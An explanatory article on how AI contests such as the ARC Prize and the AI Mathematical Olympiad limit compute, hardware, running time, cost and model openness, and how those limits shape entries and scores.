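# Limits on compute, cost and model openness in AI prize rules

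## What these prizes are and why compute affects their scores

Some artificial intelligence (AI) contests pay only if the winning system, besides scoring well, runs on limited hardware, finishes within a set time or cost, and becomes public afterwards. The best-known examples are the ARC Prize, for solving visual puzzles, and the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, for solving competition mathematics. Most of their conditions restrict compute, the amount of calculation a system uses, which can be measured in operations, machine-hours, units of text or money.

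Under such rules, a system can reach a contest's target score and win nothing. ARC Prize 2024 offered a Grand Prize of $600,000 for scoring 85% on the ARC puzzles, and nobody had claimed it when the contest closed that November. In December, an unreleased version of OpenAI's model o3 passed 85%, but it ran on OpenAI's own servers with far more compute than the prize rules allowed, and nobody outside the company could download it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called the result a breakthrough and committed the organisers to running the contest until someone produced an efficient, open-source solution at 85%.

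### The two contests

The ARC Prize uses a test that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The solver works out the rule, applies it to a new grid and draws the result. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a harder second version of the test, gives an example in which some coloured rectangles have holes in them. A shape elsewhere in the grid takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. Nothing in the task explains this rule, and it applies to no other task.

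The solver may submit two answers for each test grid, and one of them must match the correct grid exactly. The target for the main award in 2024 and 2025 was 85%. Two people who tried the original hidden tasks scored 97% and 98%.

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers divide the tasks into three sets. The public set is open to anyone for training and practice. The semi-private set, 100 tasks in the first version, is unpublished, but its tasks could leak because the organisers send them to outside companies' models for testing. The private set, another 100 tasks, stays on the competition's own offline machines. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks in each of the two hidden sets, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which presents a third version built from interactive environments, keeps the same division. A company that will not hand over its model cannot have it scored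 on the private set, which decides the prize, regardless of how much compute the model uses.

In December 2026, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that four teams in the competition had passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, with a top score of 91.25%. The target can therefore be reached under the competition's rules. o3 had reached it outside those rules about two years earlier, on an easier version of the test.

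AIMO takes its standard from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems over two days. According to AIMO Prize's *About the Prize*, the $10 million fund began in November 2023 and aims for a publicly shared AI model that can win an IMO gold medal. Half the money is a Grand Prize for the first model to perform at gold-medal standard in an AIMO-approved competition. To win it, the model must write out solutions that a panel of experts can mark as they would a student's.

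The smaller progress prizes use problems with whole-number answers, so a computer can mark them against a key, which costs much less than marking proofs. A correct number is weaker evidence than a correct proof, since a model can arrive at it through a bad argument or a lucky guess. AIMO Prize's *The Progress Prize* describes the first round, held from April to June 2024, with problems below IMO difficulty. The top five teams could share $253,952, and the rest of a $1.048 million pool was for the first team to solve at least 47 of 50 problems on each of two hidden sets.

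### How a Kaggle code competition works

Both contests have run on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. DrivenData, another host, explains that in the older kind of competition, entrants download the test questions, run their models on their own hardware and send back a file of predictions. The host sees only the file, so it cannot tell whether the predictions took a minute on a laptop or a month in a data centre, or whether a person looked through the questions first.

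In a code competition, entrants submit the program itself. According to a copy of Kaggle's documentation on Hugging Face, the entrant writes a notebook (a file of code that runs in Kaggle's environment) and tests it on sample data. Kaggle then runs the notebook on its own machines against questions the entrant has never seen, and marks the output. The host of each competition decides how long the notebook may run, on what processor, and whether it may use the internet. Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, from a handbook on Kaggle, says the format was originally meant to keep entrants from studying the test data. The format also gives entrants equal hardware, which Kaggle's documentation lists as a separate benefit. The documentation adds that winning models tend to be far simpler because they have to run within the machine's limits.

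For ARC Prize 2025, each notebook had to answer 240 hidden tasks in a single offline run. Entrants saw their semi-private score after each submission, but they saw the private score, which decided the ranking, only after the contest closed. The organisers were careful with private scores because every score reveals a little about the tasks, and over four earlier contests they had returned some 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

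Without internet access, a program cannot send out the hidden tasks or call a model on someone else's server. Entrants must therefore include any model they use in the submission. ARC Prize's general rules for 2026 list GPT and Claude as examples of models that cannot take part.

### Training compute, test-time compute and samples

The machine that Kaggle provides directly limits only test-time compute, the compute a system uses while answering the test. Entrants train their models beforehand, on any hardware they can get. Training adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to fit a large body of examples. The team that won ARC Prize 2025, for instance, relied heavily on artificial training puzzles that it had generated in advance. Kaggle's machine limits training compute only indirectly, because a very large model will not fit in its memory.

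A system can spend test-time compute in several ways, one of which is writing at greater length. Language models read and produce text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and most current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) found in *ARC Prize 2025* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC task with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000 to solve the same task. Nearly all of the extra compute used on that task was therefore wasted.

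Another way is to keep training during the test. Many of the best ARC entries adjust their model's parameters on the example grids of each hidden task before answering it, a technique called test-time training. This training counts as test-time compute because it runs on the host's machine within the time limit. An extreme case is CompressARC, a tiny network that does all of its learning at test time. It starts from random parameters for every puzzle and takes about 20 minutes on each, using one consumer graphics card.

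The third way is to try again. A sample is one complete attempt at a task, and because language models choose their words partly at random, repeated attempts come out differently. Suppose each sample is right with probability p. The chance that all of n samples are wrong is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives the result for six samples and for 1,024, the numbers per task in ARC's two tests of o3.

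| Chance that one sample is right | At least one right in 6 | At least one right in 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 6% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 64% |

For a task in the top row, 44 samples already give a 99% chance of success, so most of the 1,024 are unnecessary. A very large budget is useful for tasks in the bottom row, which the model almost never solves in a single sample but will probably solve at least once in 1,024.

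The tasks in a real test have different values of p, so using the average can mislead. For example, a model with a 20% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest is right 10% of the time overall. With six samples per task, it would get at least one right answer on about 37% of the tasks, compared with the 47% in the table. With 1,024 samples, it would reach 50%, and more sampling would not raise that.

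### From samples to a score

These percentages are not yet scores, because a contest accepts only one or two answers per question, and a person or program has to choose them from all the candidates. For example, in the first ARC competition, in 2020, the best single entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but at least one team had the right answer for 49% of them. Chollet and his colleagues treat 49% as a score that combining all the entries could have reached in 2020. That seems generous, because whoever combined them would also have needed to know which entry to trust on each task.

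The simplest way to choose an answer is a majority vote, which takes the one that comes up most often. Suppose again that 10% of samples are right, and that no single wrong answer makes up more than 5%. Among 1,024 samples, the right answer then appears about 102 times and the most common wrong answer at most about 51 times, so the vote almost always succeeds. With six samples the vote is much less reliable, because the right answer appears two or more times only 11% of the time.

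Now suppose that the model gives the same wrong answer in 30% of samples. Among 1,024 samples, that answer gets about 307 votes and the right answer about 102, so the vote is almost certain to be wrong, while a single sample has a one-in-ten chance of being right. On such a task, more compute lowers the expected score, although ARC's second guess would be correct if the right answer came second in the vote. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, such as ARC's grids and AIMO's whole numbers. It does not directly help with the written proofs that the AIMO Grand Prize requires, because two correct proofs are seldom the same text.

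Checking works better than voting where it is possible. In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had OpenAI's model GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each ARC task. He ran each program on the example grids and chose among them by how well they reproduced the known results. A wrong program can still fit the examples by accident, but this check removes most wrong programs with little computation, which makes it worthwhile to generate very large numbers of them. Chollet and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that an approach like his would reach 85% with about 100 million programs per task, at a cost of several million dollars for 100 tasks, but nobody has run it at that scale.

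A computer cannot execute reasoning written in ordinary language, so this check is not possible there. Another model has to judge the reasoning, and that model can be wrong too. The method can still score well. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports 72.9% on the semi-private set for a system that judges its own reasoning traces, at $38.99 per task in retail prices.

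From this, Chollet and colleagues concluded that a score now measures a method together with its compute budget, not the method alone. Their stated reason, that any search-based method can always score higher with more compute, is too strong. More compute does not help on tasks that a model never solves or on tasks where it tends to give the same wrong answer, and the notes to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describe scores that typically level off as models think for longer. The conclusion still holds, because until scores level off, a score reported without a compute budget is weak evidence of how good the method is.

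### Prizes, leaderboards and milestones

The highest-scoring entry may not win a prize, because it must also meet the prize's rules. In ARC Prize 2024, the team MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but chose not to publish its solution, so first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%.

ARC keeps a leaderboard for commercial models, separate from the rankings inside its Kaggle competitions. It plots each system's score against its cost per task, which is the total cost of the run divided by the number of tasks. For example, it shows that software from the company Poetiq, which makes Gemini 3 Pro revise its answers repeatedly, raised that model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the retail cost from $0.81 to $31 per task. Entries on this leaderboard cannot win the prize, but ARC still leaves out systems that cost $10,000 or more to run.

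A capability milestone is a claim about what AI can do, such as "AI has reached gold-medal standard at the IMO", which Chollet and colleagues list among the achievements of 2025. That achievement did not by itself win anyone the AIMO Grand Prize. For that prize, a model has to reach the standard in an approved competition, and its makers have to share the model.

People often use a prize's name to refer to a milestone, which can mislead when the rules change. In 2024 and 2025, the ARC Grand Prize was offered for scoring 85%. Under the 2026 rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, reaching 85% earns a $150,000 Bonus Prize, and the $275,000 Grand Prize goes to the best written account of a solution, which judges mark on six criteria. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reported that Yi-Chia Chen had won the Grand Prize after scoring 91.25%,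 so a reader could easily think the score had won it.

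## Limits on hardware and running time

The ARC Prize and AIMO cap test-time compute by fixing the type of machine Kaggle uses to run each entry and limiting how many hours the run may take. The most important part of the machine is the GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that does many calculations at once and runs nearly all language models. NVIDIA makes every GPU in this table, and its researchers have won rounds of both contests.

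| Contest | GPUs | GPU memory | Time limit | Questions per run | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize 2024 | One P100 | 16 GB | 12 hours | 100 | 7.2 minutes |
| ARC Prize 2025 | Four L4s | 96 GB | 12 hours | 240 | 3 minutes |
| ARC Prize 2026, ARC-AGI-2 | In Kaggle's rules (no RTX 6000) | – | In Kaggle's rules | – | – |
| ARC Prize 2026, ARC-AGI-3 | Two T4s, one P100 or one RTX 6000 | 16 to 96 GB | In Kaggle's rules | – | – |
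| AIMO Progress Prize 1 | In Kaggle's rules | – | In Kaggle's rules | 50 | – |
| AIMO Progress Prize 2 | Four L4s | 96 GB | 5 hours | 50 | 6 minutes |
| AIMO Progress Prize 3 | One H100 | 80 GB | 5 hours | 50 | 6 minutes |

The 2024 figures come from Chollet and colleagues, who run the ARC Prize. For 2025, ARC Prize's competition page lists the L4s, and *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), by a team of entrants, gives the 12 hours. The AIMO figures also come from entrants. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, by Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025), describes the machine on which their NVIDIA team won the second round, and *Model Capability Dominates*, by Nitarach (2026), describes the one in the third. AIMO Prize's page on the first round and ARC Prize's page on the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest defer to Kaggle for the limits.

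The GPU choices for ARC-AGI-3 come from ARC Prize's starter kit, which reserves the RTX 6000 for that contest. The launch announcement, as reposted in 71North's *Competition Launch*, promises H100s instead. The starter kit is probably more reliable, because the organisers wrote it for people about to submit.

ARC's limits have grown, but by how much depends on the measure. The contest before 2024 allowed five hours on a weaker GPU. Its best entry used all of that time, so the organisers doubled the compute, as ARC Prize (2024) explained just after the launch. They announced another doubling on the 2025 page. However, they value the machine time at about $10 per entry in 2024 and $50 in 2025, a fivefold rise. By NVIDIA's peak ratings for 16-bit arithmetic, four L4s are roughly 25 times as fast as one P100. The number of tasks in a run also rose from 100 to 240, so the average time for each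 fell by more than half. The $50 value is consistent with ARC's reported cost of $0.20 per task for the 2025 winner, which comes to $48 over 240 tasks.

### What fits in memory

A model's parameters normally have to be in GPU memory while it runs. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. At 16 bits, a common format for training, 120 billion parameters take 240 GB, three times what an H100 holds. At 4 bits they take 60 GB and fit. Storing parameters in fewer bits (quantization) makes them less precise and may reduce the model's accuracy.

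The model Nitarach used in AIMO 3 was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with 116.8 billion parameters. It filled about 75 GB of the H100's 80 GB. A participant in *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025), a thread on Lean Zulip, the chat forum for the proof language Lean, said this was roughly the largest model that was practical in that round. Nitarach describes the parameters as 8-bit, but they cannot all be, because they would then take 117 GB. The 75 GB works out at an average of about five bits per parameter.

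The last 5 GB held the model's intermediate results for the text so far, so that it did not have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. In Nitarach's system, eight attempts at a problem shared this space, each with room for 65,536 tokens. A slightly larger model would have fitted only with fewer or shorter attempts.

In AIMO 2, memory was much less of a constraint. NVIDIA's winning model had 14 billion parameters, which at 8 bits take 14 GB of the 96 GB available. A much larger model would have fitted but would have generated text too slowly, because a GPU has to read all the parameters the model uses from memory for every token. gpt-oss-120b is eight times as large as NVIDIA's model but uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the GPU has less to read per token than with NVIDIA's model.

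Memory limits a model's total size, while running time limits how many of its parameters it can use per token. Nitarach also tried Nemotron-Super-120B, which is about as large as gpt-oss-120b but uses 12 billion parameters per token. The model made three attempts per problem instead of eight and solved 23 of 50 problems, against an average of 39.3 for gpt-oss-120b. The unequal number of attempts makes it hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the model.

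Even gpt-oss-120b can be too slow for some contests. In ARC-AGI-3, a system plays games that take many moves. ARC Prize warns in *GPT OSS on Kaggle* that the model runs slowly on the RTX 6000 and advises entrants to use it only for the moves that need reasoning.

### What fits in the time

Moshkov and colleagues measured how fast their model wrote on the four L4s, which lets us calculate how much it could write in six minutes. The machine produced 210 tokens a second with 16-bit parameters and 310 with 8-bit numbers. The team then added a small network that predicts the next three tokens, which the main model can check together instead of writing them one by one. All three predictions were right about 65% of the time, and the speed rose to 554 tokens a second.

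The machine could generate about 76,000 tokens in six minutes at 210 tokens a second, and about 199,000 at 554. The model's solutions averaged about 12,500 tokens on the team's practice problems, so the machine could complete about six attempts per problem before these changes and about 16 after them. The team also tried storing the parameters in 4 bits, but accuracy on a 2024 American school competition fell from 82.7% to 72.7%, so they kept to 8 bits.

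Tight limits also change which methods are worth using. For the 2025 ARC contest, Trelis compared writing fresh programs with asking the model to improve its earlier drafts in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*. Improving drafts never gave better results on ARC-AGI-2, and Trelis estimated that it would become worthwhile only after hundreds or thousands of samples per task. Even a model with 4 billion parameters could not produce that many on four L4 GPUs in 12 hours. With a larger compute budget, improving drafts might have worked better than writing fresh programs.

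Under a time limit, making more attempts can also make each one less likely to be right. The formula for at least one success in n attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, assumes that p stays the same as n grows. Nitarach tested the smaller gpt-oss-20b with 3, 8 and 32 attempts per problem, and it solved 28.3, 31 and 26 problems. Between 8 and 32 attempts, the share of correct attempts fell from 61% to 52% because each had less time to finish. The result for 32 attempts comes from a single run, and the three runs with 8 attempts solved between 28 and 35 problems, so the size of the drop in problems solved is uncertain.

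### How entries ration their time

In AIMO 2 and 3, a program received the problems one at a time, so it had to decide how long to spend on each before seeing the next. NVIDIA's winning entry in AIMO 2 allowed 350 seconds per problem. If it finished early, it added the unused seconds to a reserve and could spend up to 210 seconds from that reserve on a later problem, for a maximum of 560. The basic allowances for 50 problems totaled 17,500 seconds, leaving a margin of 500 seconds in the five-hour (18,000-second) limit.

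The reserve filled up because the entry stopped working on a problem as soon as it seemed to have an answer. In an example from NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, 12 attempts ran side by side, and once four had reached the same answer, the program could cancel the rest and move on. It also cancelled the last few attempts when they ran much longer than the others. Moshkov and colleagues report that shorter solutions tended to be better, so these cancellations did less harm than one might expect. The risk is that four attempts agree on a wrong answer.

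The team that came fifth in AIMO 3 also stopped when four of its eight attempts at a problem agreed. It set a basic limit of 300 seconds per problem and a higher limit of 900. If every problem used 300 seconds, 3,000 seconds would remain, enough to raise five problems to 900. Nitarach's system instead divided the remaining time equally among the remaining problems. When less than 30 seconds were left, it answered zero to every remaining problem, because a wrong answer carried no extra penalty and an unfinished run could lose the whole score.

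Time limits can also exclude a method that works. Moshkov and colleagues trained a model to compare candidate solutions and pick the best. It beat majority voting in their own tests, but they could not fit it into the five-hour limit. Late in the contest they also had a more accurate model that failed to score well on Kaggle. One explanation they offer is that it wrote about 10% more tokens per solution, which disrupted a schedule that depended on finishing easy problems quickly.

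### Why the organisers set the limits

ARC Prize explained its compute limit in 2024, after limited compute had become the most common complaint about the contest. The reason was mainly efficiency. Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and the organisers argued that without a limit someone could pass the test by brute-force search, which is not how people solve the puzzles. They also mentioned the cost of hosting, and admitted that they chose the exact limit partly because they had to start somewhere. They banned internet access to reduce cheating and keep the tasks from leaking.

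Hosting costs are easy to underestimate because the host pays for every attempt, not just the winner's. Chollet and colleagues count 15,154 entries in ARC Prize 2025. At $48 each, they would have cost about $727,000, slightly more than that year's $700,000 Grand Prize. The real bill was probably lower, since some entries must have crashed or finished early. A limit of $10,000 per entry, as on ARC's separate leaderboard in 2024, could have raised the total to $150 million.

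Secrecy and equal treatment justify running entries on the host's hardware, but they are weaker arguments for a small machine. An offline computer with a hundred GPUs would keep the tasks just as secret, and entrants would be on equal terms if they all used the same one. Only cost and efficiency explain why the hardware is so modest.

A modest limit also makes it practical to repeat experiments. Nitarach ran the same AIMO 3 system 21 times to measure how much its score varied. By contrast, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's later system for writing olympiad proofs, tests most design choices on a reduced version of the system and 30 problems, because rerunning the full system is expensive.

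It is less clear that the limits reward new methods. ARC has some good examples, including the paper that won first prize in 2025, which presented a network with only 7 million parameters that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 by repeatedly revising its answer. In AIMO 3, however, Nitarach tried 23 changes to the instructions, sampling and other settings of gpt-oss-120b, and none reliably improved the score. Replacing gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, at eight attempts each, raised the score by about eight problems. Picking the best model that fitted within the limits helped an entrant most, and OpenAI had already paid to train that model.

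### Is the same machine a fair contest?

Equal hardware stops an entrant from buying a better score while the test is running, but it does not remove luck. Nitarach's 21 identical runs scored between 34 and 42 out of 50, a range as wide as the gap between the two OpenAI models. Nakago (2026), in *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*, attributed part of this variation to the random order of the problems. A program that meets several hard problems early may use up time it needs later. Nakago, who also entered AIMO 3, concluded that risky entries with a lower average score had a better chance of a prize, because only the top few scores counted. He suggested showing all the problems at the start so that programs could plan their time.

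Money makes a larger difference before the test than during it. Neither contest caps training compute, and NVIDIA's AIMO 2 entry depended on a great deal of it. The team trained Qwen2.5-14B-Base, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for eight passes over 2.2 million worked solutions generated by the much larger model DeepSeek-R1.

Moshkov and colleagues give the number of training solutions and passes, which is enough for a rough estimate of the compute used. They cut solutions off at 16,384 tokens. If the average was 10,000, eight passes come to 176 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 14 billion parameters would need about 1.5 × 10²² operations. That would take roughly 10,000 hours on an H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations a second.

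Renting H100s for the final training run would cost $20,000 to $30,000 at $2 to $3 an hour each. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and it leaves out the cost of generating the solutions, the failed experiments and Alibaba's original training. One AIMO 2 run used four L4s for five hours, equivalent to about two and a half hours on an H100 at peak speed. On these figures, the final training run used about 4,000 times as much compute as the contest allowed for answering the questions.

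This was not an absurd sum to spend on winning AIMO 2, where first prize was $262,144, but an entrant would have had to spend it without knowing the result, and few students or hobbyists could. In ARC Prize 2025, also won by an NVIDIA team, expensive work before the contest replaced work that the time limit would not have allowed during it. NVIDIA explains that, because of the entry's training puzzles, the final models needed only to recognise and adapt patterns instead of carrying out a full search.

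The advantage was smaller in AIMO 3, where everyone could download gpt-oss-120b. Nitarach did no training and scored 42 in the best run, when the top leaderboard score was 46. Nakago's team trained the same model further on 32 GPUs and found it very hard to improve with the mathematical data available to researchers. Good public models may therefore do more than equal test machines to make the contest even.

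A cap on training would be hard to enforce. Kaggle can time a program on its own computers, but it cannot see what an entrant did beforehand, and it would have to decide whether to count training done by Alibaba or OpenAI. Organisers can lend compute instead. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) describes a separate contest on understanding how models work, in which teams can apply for up to 10,000 GPU-hours on the H200, a chip similar to the H100. That would be about enough for the NVIDIA training run estimated above.

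### Capping operations instead of hours

The Alignment Research Center, which has no connection with the ARC Prize, set a more exact limit for its 2026 White-Box Estimation Challenge. Entrants receive the parameters of a small neural network and have to predict the average output of each neuron. The obvious method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results. The challenge tests whether a program can do better by analysing the parameters, and this comparison is meaningful only if both methods have the same compute.

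AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) sets the budget at 2⁴¹ (about 2.2 trillion) operations per network. Each network has 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, or about 16.8 million parameters. Running a network once takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, about 2²⁵ operations, so the budget covers about 65,536 (2¹⁶) runs.

The first phase used smaller networks but also allowed about 65,000 runs. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the organisers used about 15,000 times that budget to compute the reference answers, which implies around a billion runs per network. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an entrant who only sampled would have about 120 times the error of the reference answers.

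A library called flopscope counts the operations. In the first phase, entrants could also use other software, and the organisers converted its running time into operations at a fixed rate. The second phase bans this. Entrants may not include compiled code, run several processes at once or do any other calculation that flopscope doesn't count. They have 0.4 seconds per network for uncounted bookkeeping, and the organisers can disqualify an entry that uses any of this time for real calculation. The organisers say a fixed budget means little unless everyone's computation is counted in the same way.

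This limit on operations rewards different skills from AIMO's time limit. NVIDIA's engineers made their model write 2.6 times as fast on the same GPUs, which allowed more attempts in the time available. Speed alone would not help under a limit on operations, and guessing tokens in advance would be a disadvantage, because the model does extra calculations on guesses that it then discards.

An operation count is a better measure for comparing algorithms, but it would be difficult to use for language models. Entrants need compiled software to run them at a reasonable speed, which the White-Box rules forbid. The organisers would have to supply a version that counts operations and decide, for instance, whether an 8-bit multiplication should count as much as a 16-bit one. Even with the much simpler programs in the White-Box challenge, AIcrowd asks entrants to report operations that flopscope miscounts.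 The challenge also limits running time to 120 seconds per network and memory to 8 GB.

The meter also does not cover preparation. Entrants may include tables and trained parameters computed beforehand, so the challenge leaves the same gap as the ARC Prize and AIMO. The strict budget alone did not produce the new methods that the organisers wanted. The best entries in the first phase were mostly variations on sampling. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to give a better chance to a rival approach, which calculates the statistics of each layer from those of the layer before.

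## Limits on cost, and published or scored cost as alternatives

Organisers have to run a program on machines they control to time it or count its operations. They cannot do that with a closed model, which runs only on its owner's servers. But they can see what the model costs to use, so contests and leaderboards that admit closed models usually measure compute in money.

Organisers can cap that figure and exclude any result that costs more. They can instead publish the cost beside the score and let readers decide whether the result was worth the money. Or they can include efficiency in the score, so that a wasteful system gets fewer points even if it solves every task. ARC Prize has tried all three designs.

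### The $10,000 leaderboard

In June 2024, soon after the first ARC Prize opened, the organisers added a second leaderboard called ARC-AGI-Pub. Entrants could use the internet and closed models such as GPT-4o. The rules did not limit compute directly, but a run could cost at most $10,000. ARC valued the machine time for a prize entry that year at about $10.

The new leaderboard carried no prize. ARC Prize explained in *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* that it and many others were curious how closed models would perform. It set aside $150,000 to repay entrants' costs, up to $2,500 for each new high score. An entrant who spent the full $10,000 would therefore still pay $7,500, a gap ARC Prize left deliberately to encourage cheaper code.

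Mike Knoop, who founded the ARC Prize with Chollet, later defended the cap in an interview. According to a summary in TBPN Digest (2026), he said that the cap stops companies from using huge amounts of compute on the test, and that a system that costs $50 million to replace an hour of human work is not economically useful. That example supports having some limit, but it is too extreme to support $10,000 in particular.

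### Greenblatt's GPT-4o result

Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had the highest score when the leaderboard opened. His method chose among thousands of programs written by GPT-4o. His *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) describes a larger version, in which GPT-4o wrote about 5,100 programs for each task. The system picked the 12 most promising, showed GPT-4o what each had produced on the example grids, and collected about 3,000 attempts to fix them. The fixes raised the score on 100 public tasks from 37% to 50%.

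Greenblatt wrote that this result could not win the prize, because GPT-4o is a closed model and he had used too much compute, over 1,000 times as much per task as earlier work. He said he spent about $40,000 on calls to the model, including experiments.

ARC verified a score of 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private set, where GPT-4o without his method scored 5%. ARC Prize later reported that the verified version used 2,048 programs per task, about a quarter as many as the version in his post.

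His measurements roughly predict the drop from 50% to 42%. He scored 50% with three answers allowed per task, and 48% with two, as on the leaderboard. He found that halving the number of programs lowered the score by about 3 percentage points, so two halvings would bring 48% down to 42%. The exact match is partly luck, since he measured the 3-point loss without the fixing step, and a score from 100 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points.

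Greenblatt thought that excluding the best closed models and restricting compute so heavily made the prize worse. He argued that if a method can do a task at ten times the cost of human labour, it will probably cost far less within a few years, so higher limits give earlier warning of what AI will soon do cheaply. He granted in a footnote that Kaggle might need a heavy restriction. ARC-AGI-Pub met his complaint about closed models and part of his complaint about compute, since it allowed his model but not necessarily his full 8,000 programs.

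### The $2.50 condition of 2025

For the 2025 Grand Prize, Chollet and colleagues required "an approximate $2.5/task efficiency" as well as a score of 85%. After the contest, ARC Prize listed all five top-scoring teams at $0.20 per task. At the launch, eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* had reported a limit of $0.42.

The two lower figures both seem to come from ARC's $50 valuation of one run. Dividing $50 by all 240 hidden tasks gives about $0.20, and dividing it by the 120 tasks in one hidden set gives $0.42. An earlier version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* described Kaggle entries as having $50 for 120 tasks, which matches the second calculation. Neither figure seems to be measured from what a team used, because ARC gave the same cost for all five winners even though they ran very different systems.

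At $2.50 per task, a run over 240 tasks would cost $600, twelve times the value of the machine time that Kaggle provided. No entry could have spent that much, so the cost condition excluded no entry that the hardware limit allowed. It may simply have reflected what the organisers considered efficient.

The condition would have had some effect if closed models had been eligible. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71.7% on the semi-private tasks at a retail cost of $2.39 per task, just under the limit. At a higher reasoning setting it scored 72.1%, but the cost of $2.74 per task slightly exceeded the limit.

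### A choice of limits in the ARC-AGI-3 preview

ARC Prize's *ARC‑AGI‑3 Preview Agent Competition* gave entrants a choice between a cost cap and a hardware limit. This was an informal contest in July and August 2025, with $7,500 in prizes, in which AI systems played unfamiliar games. An entry that called paid models had to be reproducible within eight hours for less than $1,000. An entry that did its own computing, for instance by learning from trial and error during play, could run for eight hours on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card.

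These allowances were worth very different amounts of money. Renting such a card cost very roughly $0.50 to $1 an hour, so the eight hours came to $4 to $8, less than a hundredth of the $1,000 allowance.

Cheaper approaches were competitive. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that first place in the contest went to a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen, and second place to a program that mapped the game states it had seen. Both tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination. This did them little harm, because the contest ranked entries mainly by levels completed and counted actions only to break ties.

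### Why cost is hard to count

ARC Prize's testing policy counts a model's cost at public retail prices, whatever the provider pays to run it. A provider can therefore lower a model's recorded cost by cutting its prices. In August 2024, for example, OpenAI released an updated GPT-4o and halved the price of input text. Greenblatt estimated that input made up about half of his costs, so this change alone would have cut his bill by about a quarter for the same amount of computing.

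The way a user sends requests also affects the cost. Greenblatt's instructions to GPT-4o were about 30,000 tokens long. He saved money by asking for 16 or 32 programs per request instead of paying for the instructions again for each program. He thought asking for 128 at a time would have roughly halved his costs, but requests of that size usually failed.

A model that nobody can buy yet has no retail price. In his Manifold forecasting question about ARC-AGI-Pub, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, Greenblatt wrote that it was unclear how the $10,000 limit should apply to such models. ARC sometimes uses the price of a similar model, but the resulting estimate can be far off. Chollet and colleagues later estimated that the low-compute o3-preview cost $200 per task, ten times the original figure.

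For entrants who run their own models, the cost depends on whether they already own the hardware. Eight hours on an RTX 5090 uses less than a dollar of electricity, but the card's list price at launch was $2,000. The preview contest avoided this problem by specifying the card. ARC avoids it on its public leaderboard by paying for rented machines when it checks an entry and counting the rent towards the $10,000.

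A cap on the whole run also allows less per task as the number of tasks grows. A $10,000 cap comes to $100 per task for the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, $83 for the 120 of ARC-AGI-2 and $182 per game for the 55 of ARC-AGI-3. Unlike a cap on each task, a cap on the whole run lets a system save money on easy tasks and spend it on hard ones, much as AIMO entries do with time.

A cap per task lets the organisers stop an expensive run early. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the model had gone over $10,000 in testing. ARC Prize still published the model's score of 1.5% and announced a hard maximum cost per game for future tests.

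### Publishing cost beside the score

ARC began reporting cost with its scores in March 2025, when it launched ARC-AGI-2, to distinguish intelligence from brute-force search. It limits compute in the contest for the same reason. According to the technology news site The Decoder, a panel of people solved every task at about $17 per task, while the low-compute version of o3 solved 4% at about $200 per task.

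On ARC's plot of score against cost, the best systems are at the top left, and lines connect results for the same model at different reasoning settings. Plotting each setting is more informative than giving one score per model, as the results for Opus 4.8 show.

| Reasoning setting | ARC-AGI-1 score | Retail cost per task | ARC-AGI-2 score | Retail cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0% | $0.67 | 62.2% | $1.68 |
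| Medium | 91.5% | $0.91 | 71.7% | $2.39 |
| High | 92.0% | $1.04 | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| Max | 92.5% | $2.33 | Not completed | – |

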